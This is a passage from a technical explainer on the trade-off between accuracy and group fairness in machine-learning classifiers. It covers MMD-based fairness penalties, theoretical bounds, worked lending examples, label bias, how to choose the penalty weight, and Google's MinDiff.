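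| Method | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap (points) | Equalized odds gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAFTR | 66.4% | 47.7 | 42.4 |
| CFAIR | 66.0% | 34.9 | 26.8 |
| FCRL | 60.1% | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| sIPM | 71.5% | 28.7 | 25.7 |
| MMD-B-Fair, marginal | 69.9% | 21.0 | 18.7 |
| MMD-B-Fair, conditional | 69.5% | 11.0 | 7.7 |

The conditional version is the best compromise between accuracy and fairness. Its accuracy is two points lower than sIPM's, but its demographic parity gap is less than half as large. FCRL is fairer but much less accurate. The LAFTR and CFAIR rows are somewhat suspect, because each method's demographic parity figure is the same to one decimal place on all five tasks.

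The gaps also show that even the better representations are far from hiding age. If they hid it completely, every demographic parity gap would be zero. The marginal version, which aims for that, had a gap of 34 points on its worst task. This doesn't contradict the probe result, even if both came from the same penalty weight. When 76% of people belong to one group, a probe's most accurate strategy can be to always guess that group, even though Z contains a good deal of information about age.

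## Why accuracy falls, and by how much it must

When a penalised model loses accuracy, some of the loss may come from imperfect training. The rest follows from the data, and no method can avoid it. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove a lower limit on the errors of any classifier:

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |b₀ − b₁| − |r₀ − r₁|

For each group, e is the error rate, b is the base rate, and r is the share approved, so |r₀ − r₁| is the demographic parity gap.

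The proof starts within one group. If 60 of 100 men would repay and the lender approves 50 men, it must have misjudged at least 10. In general, the approval rate differs from the base rate by at most the error rate, so |b − r| ≤ e. Now go from b₀ to b₁ in three steps: from b₀ to r₀, from r₀ to r₁, and from r₁ to b₁. The direct distance can't exceed the three steps together:

|b₀ − b₁| ≤ e₀ + |r₀ − r₁| + e₁

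Subtracting the gap from both sides gives the bound.

In the lending example, where the base rates are 60% and 40%, the error rates for men and women under demographic parity add up to at least 0.20. The example's demographic-parity rule reaches this limit exactly, with 10 wrong decisions among 100 men and 10 among 100 women, so the limit cannot be raised in general.

### The bound on Adult

The base rates in Adult differ by 0.197, so that is the limit under exact parity. Zhao and Gordon used this data to train an ordinary network and four versions of it with an adversarial penalty. The last column below gives their bound for each measured gap.

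| Penalty weight λ | Overall error | Sum of the two groups' error rates | Demographic parity gap | Lower limit on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.7% | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 0.278 | 0.190 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 0.286 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.169 |

The sum of the error rates is always above the lower bound. Even for the ordinary network it is 0.275, while the bound at exact parity is 0.197, so the bound alone would allow parity with no loss of accuracy. The results are consistent with the theory, as Zhao and Gordon say, but the theory doesn't explain the size of the losses. Between λ = 5 and λ = 50, the bound rises by 0.004 while the sum of the error rates rises by 0.065.

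The bound measures distance from a perfect predictor, and models on Adult are far from perfect. A perfect predictor would lose at least 6.4 points of overall accuracy under parity. The loss is smallest when all the errors fall on women, the smaller group, with 19.7% of them wrongly predicted to have a high income.

The bound is a useful check on very accurate models. If a vendor reports 98% accuracy in both groups, and their base rates differ by 20 percentage points, the error rates add up to 0.04 and the parity gap is at least 0.20 − 0.04 = 0.16. This holds however small an MMD the vendor reports. A small MMD alongside such high accuracy suggests that the kernel is failing to detect a difference between the groups' representations.

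### An example with an exact answer

The bound does not account for how hard Y is to predict, so finding the actual loss in accuracy requires a model of the data. In a simple example, two groups are of equal size, and the only input X is a signal that is positive for 60% of group 0 and 30% of group 1. In both groups, 80% of people with a positive signal and 20% of those with a negative signal would repay. Without a penalty, the lender approves everyone with a positive signal, which gives an accuracy of 0.80 and a demographic parity gap of 0.30.

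Suppose first that the encoder receives A as well as the signal. Closing the gap then requires rejecting some people in group 0 with a positive signal, or approving some in group 1 with a negative one. People in the same group with the same signal are indistinguishable, so the choice among them is random. Each change replaces a decision that is right 80% of the time with one that is right 20% of the time. Closing the whole gap requires changing the decision for 15% of all applicants, so accuracy falls by 0.15 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.09, to 0.71.

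If the encoder's only input is the signal, it has to treat everyone with the same signal alike. The gap is then 0.3 times the difference between the approval rates for positive and negative signals, so exact parity requires ignoring the signal. Since 47% of applicants would repay, the lender then maximizes accuracy by rejecting everyone, which gives an accuracy of 0.53.

Parity lowers accuracy by 27 points in the second case and 9 in the first. If the lender rejects three people with positive signals at random, on average two come from group 0 and one from group 1, so it takes three random rejections to narrow the gap in acceptance rates as much as one rejection aimed at group 0. The base rates are 56% and 38%, so Zhao and Gordon's bound allows an accuracy of up to 0.91 in either case.

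Between the extremes, the best accuracy at a gap of g lies on a straight line:

accuracy = 0.71 + 0.3g if the encoder sees A

accuracy = 0.53 + 0.9g if it sees only the signal

Training doesn't choose g directly. It minimises the error plus λ times a penalty. Let Z be the decision itself, 0 or 1. With a linear kernel, the squared MMD is then exactly g². A Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1 gives 0.787g², which only rescales λ. If the encoder sees A, the loss is

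0.29 − 0.3g + λg²

and its minimum is at g = 0.15/λ. For λ below 0.5 this formula gives a gap wider than 0.30, so the lender does best to leave its decisions unchanged. If the encoder sees only the signal, the minimum is at g = 0.45/λ, and the penalty has no effect until λ passes 1.5.

| λ | Gap, encoder sees A | Accuracy, encoder sees A | Gap, signal only | Accuracy, signal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
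| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.755 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.725 | 0.15 | 0.665 |
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.715 | 0.045 | 0.571 |
| 100 | 0.0015 | 0.710 | 0.0045 | 0.534 |

No value of λ brings the gap to zero. Narrowing the gap by a small fixed amount always lowers accuracy equally, but the rate at which it reduces the penalty, 2λg, shrinks with the gap. Halving a small gap therefore requires doubling λ. Setting λ = 1 halves the gap in one setting and leaves it unchanged in the other, so the value of λ alone is a poor guide to how fair a model is.

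If the penalty is λg instead of λg², the error and the penalty are both linear in g, so the minimum is always at one end of g's range. When the encoder receives A as input, the gap stays at 0.30 while λ is below 0.3 and drops to zero above it. When the encoder receives only the signal, the drop comes at λ = 0.9.

### The cutoffs behind the best trade-off

The jump occurs because the signal takes only two values. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, use a general rule for decisions that may depend on A. For a penalty of λ times the unsquared gap, the best classifier approves a person when the probability of Y = 1 exceeds

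½ + λ/(2π₀) in the group with the higher approval rate

½ − λ/(2π₁) in the other group

where π₀ and π₁ are the groups' shares of the population. In the example both shares are ½, so the cutoffs are 0.5 + λ and 0.5 − λ. At λ = 0.3 they reach 0.8 and 0.2, and everyone whose decision could change does so at once. When probabilities vary from person to person, the cutoffs pass people gradually and the gap falls smoothly. It reaches zero at a finite λ, which is never larger than the larger group's share, or about 0.67 on Adult.

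The smaller group's cutoff moves further, because one extra approval changes the approval rate more in a smaller group. On Adult, a λ of 0.1 raises the cutoff for men by 0.07 and lowers it for women, the smaller group, by 0.15.

Sharma and colleagues use the rule to estimate the lowest possible error at each gap. The estimate needs only each person's group and the probability c that Y = 1. For a given λ, they compute the cutoffs on one half of the data and apply them to the other. Each approved person adds 1 − c to the expected error, and each rejected person adds c. Repeating this for a range of λ traces the whole curve without training any penalised models. On Adult, they took the probabilities from a logistic regression, and the estimated curve still had lower error than every fairness method they compared it with.

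A developer could run this calculation before deciding whether a penalty's effect on accuracy is acceptable. Unlike the base-rate bound, it accounts for how unpredictable the label is. But the result is only as accurate as the probabilities used, and it assumes that the decision may use A. The lowest error may be much higher for an encoder that receives only X.

Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, state the corresponding rule for decisions that can't use A. For two groups of equal size, and with λ on the scale used here, the lender approves when

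P(Y = 1 given x) > ½ + λ(2q(x) − 1)

where q(x) is the probability that someone with features x belongs to the group with the higher approval rate. In the example, two-thirds of people with a positive signal belong to group 0, so their cutoff is ½ + λ/3. It reaches 0.8 at λ = 0.9, where the jump occurs.

If the features identify everyone's group, q(x) is always 0 or 1, and this becomes the rule for decisions that use A. In the example, adding a column that revealed only the group would raise the best accuracy at parity from 0.53 to 0.71. Deleting proxies for sex can therefore lower the best accuracy at parity, because the encoder relies on them to identify which people's scores to correct.

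### The shape of the whole curve

These rules describe single decisions. Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti (2022), in *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning*, instead compute the best representation at each λ, for encoders built from kernel functions of X. They replace the prediction error with a measure of statistical dependence and choose Z to maximise

Dep(Z, Y) − λ · Dep(Z, A)

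Dep adds up the squared covariances between each component of Z and a set of functions of the label or attribute. With this measure, the problem can be solved exactly through an eigenvalue equation like the one in principal component analysis. This gives uncorrelated components, each scored by its dependence on Y minus λ times its dependence on A. The encoder keeps the components whose score isn't negative, so λ also determines how many numbers Z should contain. For employment status in New York, the best number of components was three at λ = 0 and fell as λ rose.

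When only the signal is visible in the worked example, the encoder has one possible component. If Dep uses the same kernel for Y and A, the encoder keeps the signal when λ is below about 3.9 and drops it entirely above that. It can't shrink the component gradually, because the method fixes each component's variance at about one.

Sadeghi and colleagues compared their curve with those of neural encoders on census records from Washington and New York, where A was age, and on celebrity photographs, where A combined gender and age. Their encoder achieved considerably better combinations of accuracy and fairness. One of the neural encoders was trained with a penalty on HSIC, which detects every kind of dependence, so in principle it should have done as well. Sadeghi and colleagues attribute its shortfall to gradient descent, which may not find the best solution. Some of the accuracy loss in published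 experiments is therefore probably avoidable.

Their curve may show A as completely hidden when it is not. For a binary attribute, Dep(Z, A) is proportional to the squared distance between the two groups' average representations, which is the squared MMD with a linear kernel. Sadeghi and colleagues argue that Z is approximately normal in practice and that their measure then captures all dependence, but without that assumption it compares only the groups' averages.

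Ni and Huo (2025), in *Kernel-based Equalized Odds*, work with the MMD itself. They reweight the people in group 1 so that its base rate equals that of group 0, and then compute the MMD between group 0 and the reweighted group 1. Call this E. They show that

MMD(Z given A = 0, Z given A = 1) ≥ |b₀ − b₁| × S − E

where S is the MMD between people with Y = 1 and people with Y = 0 inside group 1. The argument is again a matter of distances. Reweighting moves group 1's average feature list by exactly |b₀ − b₁| × S, and afterwards it lies E away from that of group 0. If E is zero, the two sides are equal, as in the earlier formula for the conflict between marginal and conditional matching.

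For a kernel with a maximum of 1, they also prove that half the marginal MMD is the largest parity gap among heads that approve a person with probability (1 + f(z))/2, where f has a norm of at most 1. Suppose Z equals the label, the base rates are those of Adult, and the kernel is Gaussian with bandwidth 1. Then S is 0.887, so the marginal MMD is 0.175 and the largest gap in this class is 0.087. A head that approves exactly the people with a positive label has a gap of 0.197, but its hard cutoff puts it outside the class.

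Minimising E does not guarantee equalized odds, even when Y and A are independent, because differences within the two labels can cancel. Ni and Huo, who recommend E as a penalty, write that in this case it enforces both demographic parity and equalized odds. Suppose half of each group would repay a loan. In group 0 the repayers have Z = 1 and the defaulters Z = 0, and in group 1 it is the other way round. Half of each group then has Z = 1, so E is zero. But a lender that approves everyone with Z = 1 approves all the repayers in group 0 and none in group 1. The two-term conditional penalty would be above zero here. Their paper is theoretical and includes no experiments showing how often such cancellation happens in training.

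Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, studies equalized odds, which Xu calls separation. The axes of Xu's curve are utility and the violation of separation, both measured as information. Utility is I(Ŷ; Y), the information the prediction carries about the label. The violation is I(Ŷ; A | Y), the information the prediction carries about the attribute once the label is known. It is zero exactly when equalized odds holds.

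Xu proves that the best curve is concave if the lender may choose at random between two models and reveals which one it used. Using one model with probability t and the other with probability 1 − t gives a point on the straight line between them, so the best curve never falls below that line. Each further reduction in the violation therefore lowers utility by at least as much as the previous reduction of the same size.

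Mixing also works for accuracy and the demographic parity gap, and it gives a simple test of whether training has gone wrong. In Zhao and Gordon's results, a lender could use the λ = 5 model seven times in eight and otherwise predict a low income, which would give a gap of 0.028 and an error of about 17.6%. The λ = 50 model has the same gap but an error of 20.1%, so at least 2.5 percentage points of its error were unnecessary.

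### When equalized odds must cost something

A perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds, so no bound based on base rates alone can show a cost. Xu finds that a trade-off isn't necessary in full generality, and gives two conditions under which it is:

1. X is independent of A among people with the same label.
2. Every combination of A and Y that could occur does occur. With two groups and two labels, none of the four cells is empty.

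Under these conditions, no predictor that satisfies equalized odds carries more information about Y than the best one that uses X alone. The proof takes a predictor f(X, A) that satisfies equalized odds and sets A to the same value a₀ for everyone. Among people with a given label, X has the same distribution in both groups, so f(X, a₀) has the same distribution in both groups that f(X, A) had in group a₀. By equalized odds, f(X, A) also had that distribution in the other group. The predictions f(X, a₀) therefore have the same relationship to the label as f(X, A), although they use only X.

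Any extra utility from A therefore requires violating equalized odds. But under the same conditions, a model that uses only X satisfies equalized odds without any penalty, so the trade-off Xu proves is between using A and leaving it out.

The worked example fails the first condition. Among people who would repay, the signal is positive for 86% of group 0 and 63% of group 1, so equalized odds lowers accuracy even for a model that never uses A. Under equalized odds, the best accuracy is 0.735 if the encoder is given A, compared with 0.71 under demographic parity. It falls to 0.53 if the encoder is given only the signal. Equalized odds therefore does not reduce the accuracy of a perfect predictor, but it can reduce the accuracy of an imperfect one nearly as much as demographic parity does.

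On Adult, Xu found that a network without access to the sex attribute had a violation close to zero, and that a network with access carried more information about income but had a larger violation. Xu takes the first result as consistent with the independence condition. This is weak evidence, because the condition applies to all of X and Xu measured only one model's predictions. The condition is false in the full dataset, because the values "husband" and "wife" reveal sex at any income.

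### Attributes that are pure nuisance

If A is unrelated to Y, the base rates are equal and Zhao and Gordon's bound is zero. Removing A can then improve accuracy, as removing lighting did with the face photographs. Sadeghi and colleagues chose moderately associated pairs of labels and attributes for their experiments, because they hold that there is no trade-off when the dependence is negligible.

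Parity can lower accuracy even when base rates are equal. Suppose 30% of each group would repay, and the features identify the repayers perfectly in group 0 but are useless in group 1. The most accurate lender approves 30% of group 0 and nobody in group 1, and is right 85% of the time. The most accurate way to reach parity is to also approve a random 30% of group 1, which lowers overall accuracy to 79%. Parity leaves accuracy unchanged only if the most accurate decisions already have equal approval rates, which depends on how well the features predict Y in each group as well as on the base rates.

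### Biased labels

All the accuracy figures so far measure agreement with the recorded labels, which may be wrong. Some researchers argue that the trade-off is partly an artefact of measuring accuracy this way. If the labels understate how many people in one group succeed, a fairer model may look less accurate when it is more accurate.

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove a version of this claim. They assume that the best possible rule approves the same share of both groups and has the same error rate in each. In the training data, some of group 1's positive examples are missing, some are labeled negative, or both. In their illustration, a third of the people in group 1 whom the best rule approves are truly negative. Once two-thirds of the group's positive examples are missing, negatives outnumber positives even among those people, so an ordinary learner rejects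 the whole group.

Their main result is that the most accurate classifier on the biased data, subject to equal opportunity, is the best classifier on the true data. It requires that the labels are not too noisy and that group 0 is large enough. Equal opportunity works because the missing or mislabelled positives are a random selection. Those that remain are still typical, so the best rule approves the same share of them as before. The other two criteria are more fragile:

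| Defect in group 1's training data | Best rule satisfies demographic parity | Best rule satisfies equalized odds | Best rule satisfies equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some positives are missing | No | Yes | Yes |
| Some positives appear as negatives | Yes | No | Yes |

A numerical example shows how misleading recorded accuracy can be. In each of two identical groups of equal size, half the people have a positive signal, and again 80% of those people and 20% of the others would repay. But the records wrongly list half of group 1's repayers as defaulters, so only 40% of its people with a positive signal appear to repay. A learner that uses A therefore rejects everyone in group 1. Under equal opportunity, it approves people with a positive signal in both groups.

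| | Accuracy on recorded labels | Accuracy on true labels |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.775 | 0.65 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.725 | 0.80 |

The constraint appears to cost 5 points and actually gains 15.

However, the records look the same if people in group 1 really do repay half as often, and then the constraint does lower accuracy by 5 points. We cannot tell the two cases apart from the data, so anyone who calls a trade-off an artefact needs outside evidence about the labels. Blum and Stangl point to such evidence for some crimes, where arrest rates differ greatly between groups although the crimes are about equally common in both.

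The argument is therefore much stronger for COMPAS than for Adult. The COMPAS label is rearrest, with rates of 52.9% for black defendants and 40.0% for the others. Assuming every rearrest reflects a real offence, the true reoffending rates would be equal if the other defendants were about 24% less likely to be rearrested after reoffending. Policing could conceivably differ by that much, and the dataset can't rule it out. Adult's label is income. Unfair pay may cause much of the income difference between men and women, but that doesn't make the recorded incomes wrong, and a model that predicts equal incomes would predict them badly.

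Blum and Stangl's result also needs the label errors to be random. If officials mislabel mainly the repayers with unusual job histories, the remaining positives are no longer typical and the guarantee fails. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) tested the effect of label errors by flipping positive labels in the disadvantaged group's training data. Even a weak bias had a sizeable effect on fairness, and label bias did considerably more harm than under-representing the group.

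### Different data at deployment

A trade-off measured on the training population can also vanish when the association between A and Y changes, as happened in Veitch and colleagues' tests on text. An ordinary model uses A because A helped prediction in training, so it loses accuracy when A no longer helps.

But *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023), which extends Blum and Stangl's recovery result, warns that fairness guarantees can also fail when training and deployment data differ, leaving a model less accurate and less fair than intended. A penalty helps when the change breaks the link between A and Y, but it gives no general protection against other changes.

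### Better information

The largest study to report no trade-off concerns property tax in the United States. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, used 26 million home sales from 95% of counties. Local officials estimate each home's value and tax it in proportion. In this study, an assessment is unfair if it is regressive, meaning it overvalues cheap homes relative to expensive ones. Officials who know little about a home tend to guess near the local average, which makes assessments regressive.

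In the first experiment, Smith and colleagues predicted sale prices for 2,059 counties, once with three property characteristics and once with all available characteristics. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of these. In the second, they added neighbourhood data from the census to the existing assessments in 1,619 counties. Both measures changed significantly in 238 counties, and both improved in 229 of these.

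The result doesn't always hold. Owners of expensive homes appeal their assessments more often than owners of cheap homes, and in Cook County, Illinois, they do so at four times the rate. A successful appeal makes assessments more accurate because it corrects an error, but it also lowers the tax on expensive homes and so makes the system more regressive.

These findings are consistent with the bounds. A perfectly accurate assessment is perfectly fair by this definition, whereas a perfectly accurate lender violates demographic parity whenever base rates differ. The improvements also came from new features rather than a penalty. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that trade-offs may be more common where assessors already do nearly as well as their data allow.

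If the signal in the worked example identified repayers perfectly, the unconstrained lender's accuracy would rise from 0.80 to 1 and its demographic parity gap would narrow from 0.30 to 0.18. Accuracy and fairness would improve together, as they did in the counties. If the encoder sees A, the best accuracy at exact parity would also rise, from 0.71 to 0.91, but it would still be 9 points below the unconstrained lender's.

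## Setting the penalty weight and reading the trade-off curve

The same penalty weight λ can halve the fairness gap between two groups in one setting and leave it unchanged in another. A developer therefore has to train models at several values of λ, measure the accuracy and fairness gap of each, and choose among them.

### Running the sweep

1. Divide the data into training, validation and test sets. Train the model without a penalty, using several random seeds, and record its accuracy, its fairness gap and its MMD.
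2. Train again at weights spaced by powers of ten, with the same seeds.
3. Measure accuracy and gap on the validation data, average them over the seeds and plot one against the other. This plot is the trade-off curve.
4. Discard dominated points, meaning settings that another setting beats on one measure and at least equals on the other.
5. Choose among the remaining points with a tolerance fixed before the sweep.
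6. Evaluate the chosen model once on the test data.

The unpenalised model's prediction loss and squared MMD can help in choosing a range of λ to sweep. If they are 0.32 and 0.02, the two terms of the training loss are equal at λ = 16, so a sweep from 0.1 to 1,000 covers roughly two powers of ten on either side. Switching the penalty on late may also help. In preliminary experiments for *FairSplit*, penalties worked better on a classifier that had already learned the task, so every fairness method in that comparison was trained without its penalty for the first 50 of 150 steps.

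The next table gives invented results for a sweep on data like Adult.

| λ | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap (points) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 17.0 | Keep |
| 0.1 | 84.9% | 17.2 | Worse than λ = 0 on both measures |
| 1 | 84.6% | 13.0 | Keep |
| 10 | 83.4% | 4.6 | Keep |
| 100 | 81.2% | 2.0 | Keep |
| 1,000 | 75.0% | 2.4 | Worse than λ = 100 on both measures |

The plot should also include the model that gives everyone the more common label. On the Adult dataset, this model is right about 75% of the time and has no gap, so a penalised model with lower accuracy is not worth using, however small its gap.

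Raising λ doesn't always narrow the parity gap. When Liu and colleagues raised the weight on their Cauchy–Schwarz penalty from 0.01 to 0.05 on Adult, the gap fell from 6.7 to 2.8 points, but at 0.1 it was markedly wider. Some of these reversals are noise, so the sweep needs several seeds. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* plots the average accuracy over five runs against the largest gap among them, because a lender will deploy only one model, which might be the worst.

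Using the test data only once matters because choosing the setting with the smallest measured gap tends to select one whose gap was underestimated by chance. Suppose 17 settings all have a true gap of 3 points, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The smallest of the 17 measured gaps will average about 1.2 points. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026) is a good example of how to report a sweep. Every method gets 17 weights, including zero, all declared in advance. Each point averages ten seeds and has a 95% confidence interval, and each fitted model is evaluated on the test data only once.

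### Choosing a point

A developer can cap the gap and choose the most accurate setting under the cap, or set a minimum accuracy and choose the setting with the smallest gap that meets the minimum. In the invented sweep, a cap of 5 points leads to λ = 10, while a minimum accuracy of 80.75% (95% of the unpenalised accuracy) leads to λ = 100.

Researchers comparing methods often set a minimum for predictive performance. In *Exploiting MMD and Sinkhorn Divergences for Fair and Transferable Representation Learning*, Oneto, Donini and colleagues (2020) shortlist the settings whose cross-validation error is close to the best, then choose the one with the smallest gap. Their grid has 5,355 settings because they tune the size of Z and another regularisation weight along with λ. *FairSplit* keeps settings that reach at least 95% of the unpenalised model's average precision, a measure of how well the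 scores rank positives above negatives.

This kind of rule tends to use up all the performance loss it allows. On Adult, average precision without a penalty was 76.7, so a 95% floor is 72.9, and the eight fairness methods in *FairSplit* ended between 72.8 and 74.5. A 95% floor on accuracy also permits a large loss when one label is common. On Adult, it would let accuracy fall from 85.6% to 81.3%, which gives up 41% of the model's advantage over always guessing a low income. A tolerance stated as a share of that advantage is easier to interpret.

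A cap on the gap makes more sense when a law or policy sets the limit. Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, base their measures on the 80% rule, under which the disadvantaged group's approval rate should be at least 80% of the other group's. Because this rule limits a ratio, the gap it allows depends on the approval rate. If a lender approves 50% of men, the rule allows a gap of 10 points, but if it approves only 5%, the rule allows 1 point. Rahman and colleagues also ask stakeholders, rather than developers alone, to decide how much weight to give accuracy and each fairness measure. This seems right, because the trade-off curve doesn't determine how much accuracy a narrower gap is worth.

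Some papers reduce the curve to one number, such as the area on one side of it. This helps when two curves don't cross, but it can hide where a method fails. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) proposes a classifier whose trade-off a user can adjust after training, and uses one such measure, the hypervolume, to compare it with other methods. In one of these comparisons, on celebrity photographs, the mean difference favoured the new method but the median slightly favoured the other. A lender that needs a gap below 3 points should compare methods at that gap.

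### A fixed weight or a limit on the MMD

A fixed weight requires only one training run. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) trains an autoencoder with an MMD weight of 10 and a Gaussian kernel whose bandwidth is about 0.71. That weight wouldn't carry over to a project with a different bandwidth or scale of Z. In *FairSplit*, the best weight for a penalty on HSIC, the kernel measure of dependence, also varied by dataset, from 70 on Adult to 200 on COMPAS and 300 on a set of face photographs.

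The alternative is to fix the largest acceptable MMD and let a search find the weight:

minimise the prediction error, subject to MMD² ≤ δ²

The search trains a model at the midpoint of a range of weights. If the MMD is too large, the search continues in the upper half of the range, and otherwise in the lower half. In the earlier lending example where the encoder sees A, the gap is 0.15/λ. A search between 0 and 10 for a gap of 0.05 would try λ = 5 (gap 0.03), 2.5 (0.06), 3.75 (0.04) and 3.125 (0.048), approaching the exact answer, 3.

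*Fair Representation Learning with Maximum Mean Discrepancy Distance Constraint* (Lopotenco, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses a search of this kind with a second limit, on how far the representation may move from the unconstrained one. The search raises λ if the groups are still too far apart and lowers it if the representation has moved too far. When a model exceeds both limits, both ends of the range move to the same weight and the search gets stuck, which suggests that no weight satisfies both limits.

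Lopotenco and colleagues tested it on 1,000 records from Adult with t-SNE, a method that arranges data points on a plane for plotting. When the MMD was about a fiftieth of its original value, men and women looked well mixed, but the two income groups still stayed fairly separate. The evidence is thin because they judge the result from plots, with no accuracy figures, and because t-SNE positions only the points it is given, so there is no encoder to apply to new people.

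The bisection search assumes that a larger weight always gives a smaller MMD, which noisy training can violate. It can also fail if the penalty uses the unsquared MMD, as the algorithm of Lopotenco and colleagues does, although their formula squares it. In the lending example, an unsquared penalty makes the gap jump from 0.30 to zero at λ = 0.3, so no weight gives a gap of 0.05. Sharma and colleagues can safely use bisection to trace the theoretical frontier because they search over cutoffs for known probabilities and don't retrain a network.

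The more basic weakness is the choice of δ. An MMD of 0.05 does not correspond to a fixed gap in approval rates, and if δ is below the noise in the estimate, the search will keep raising λ to remove a difference that may not exist. A developer with a limit in mind for that gap should search on the gap itself, measured on validation data. A sweep over powers of ten, followed by a few extra weights between the two points nearest the limit, does this and also reveals any reversals.

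### MinDiff

Google's MinDiff is the best-documented use of an MMD penalty in working products. Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, designed it for systems where a positive prediction harms the user, such as flagging a comment as abusive. They wanted equal false positive rates, so that innocent comments from both groups would be flagged equally often. This is equal opportunity applied to Y = 0. The loss is

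error + λ · MMD²(scores given A = 0 and Y = 0, scores given A = 1 and Y = 0)

Prost and colleagues call their penalty MMD, but their formula is the biased estimate of squared MMD. The penalty compares the model's scores rather than the representation Z. Training requires the protected attribute A for only some of the examples, and the finished model doesn't use it.

An earlier version of MinDiff penalised the correlation between the score and A among the same examples. Prost and colleagues compared the two versions on Adult, using a network with 64 hidden units, batches of 256 and 20 training runs for each penalty weight. Without a penalty, the network was 84.5% accurate and its false positive rates for men and women differed by 0.12.

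The correlation penalty reduced the gap to 0.02 at best, while accuracy fell from about 85% to 65%. Predicting a low income for everyone would be ten points more accurate and have no gap. The MMD penalty brought the gap below 0.01 while keeping accuracy above 83%. At small weights the two penalties performed about equally, and Gaussian and Laplacian kernels gave similar results.

Prost and colleagues suggest that correlation falls short because it matches only the means and variances of the scores. For a two-valued attribute, it matches only the means, because the correlation is zero whenever the two means are equal, as is the MMD with a linear kernel.

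The task also suits MMD. A batch of 256 contains about 74 low-earning women on average, enough for a fairly stable estimate. A penalty on high earners would have been based on about nine women per batch.

#### The bandwidth study

The Gaussian kernel in MinDiff is exp(−(s − s′)²/l²) for scores s and s′, so a length l of 0.1 corresponds to a bandwidth σ of about 0.07. Prost and colleagues varied l at λ = 0.1, 1 and 5. Accuracy fell slightly as l decreased from 10 to 0.1 and sharply below 0.1, while the gap was smallest at intermediate lengths. The best compromise was between 0.1 and 0.5, close to the standard deviation of the scores, and they suggest that setting l near this standard deviation should work for other data.

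The rule is a sensible starting point, but because the experiment fixes λ, it can't separate the effect of the length from the effect of a stronger penalty. A fair comparison of lengths would require sweeping λ at each length and comparing the resulting curves. Prost and colleagues left out the curves because they were hard to read.

#### Two production systems

The first system flags undesirable items, with a cutoff chosen to catch a fixed share of them. The protected group's false positive rate was 5.22 times the majority's with the correlation penalty and 2.82 times with MMD, which achieved this without hurting overall performance. Prost and colleagues don't name the product or give the ratio for a model trained without a penalty.

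A ratio of 2.82 is a large improvement but still a large disparity. The disparity may remain because the MMD responds to differences across all the scores, whereas the ratio can depend on only a few of the highest. If the false positive rates were 0.28% and 0.10%, the ratio would be 2.8, but moving just 0.18% of the protected group's innocent items below the cutoff would make the rates equal and barely change the MMD.

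The second system recommends items by predicting which ones a user will click. Prost and colleagues measured how often the model ranks a clicked item above an unclicked one, and compared this accuracy for clicked items inside and outside a subgroup. They applied the penalty to the difference between the two items' scores. The correlation version cut the total gap by 60%, and MMD cut the remaining gap by 65%, to 14% of the original. In live tests, the effect on overall performance was neutral.

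#### After 2019

Google open-sourced MinDiff in 2020 in its TensorFlow Model Remediation library, and researchers still use the method as a baseline. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) reimplements MinDiff, keeps the kernel length of 0.1, and handles more than two groups by matching each group's distribution to the overall distribution.

*Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (2022) applies MinDiff to false negatives, matching the groups' scores among people with Y = 1, in networks with more parameters than they need to fit the training data. Any conditional penalty on scores can fail in such networks. If the network gives every training example with Y = 1 a score near 1, the groups' scores match on the training data and the penalty is almost zero, even if the gap is wide on new people. Raising λ then changes very little. A trade-off curve that hardly moves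 as λ increases by several powers of ten is a sign of this problem. Stopping training earlier or using a smaller network may solve it.

### The comparison by Liu and colleagues

In December 2025, Liu and colleagues compared MMD with several other penalties on five datasets, using ten random splits of each. The table shows the effect of the MMD penalty on three of the datasets. The unpenalised model beats guessing the more common label by some margin, and the last column gives the share of that margin that the penalty removed.

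| Data and attribute | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap (points) | Equal opportunity gap (points) | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 85.6% → 81.9% | 16.5 → 2.5 | 8.4 → 17.5 | 36% |
| Adult, race | 84.4% → 83.1% | 13.5 → 2.6 | 9.3 → 3.3 | 14% |
| COMPAS, sex | 66.9% → 64.8% | 13.2 → 3.1 | 11.4 → 3.2 | 17% |
| COMPAS, race | 67.0% → 64.4% | 17.2 → 4.4 | 19.4 → 5.6 | 21% |
| ACS income, sex | 82.0% → 80.9% | 10.3 → 2.5 | 2.1 → 4.9 | 5% |
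| ACS income, race | 81.2% → 80.2% | 10.1 → 1.5 | 7.4 → 4.0 | 5% |

The penalty removed roughly three-quarters or more of the parity gap in every case. The loss of accuracy varied much more, and was largest when the protected attribute was sex in the Adult dataset, where men and women have very different base rates.

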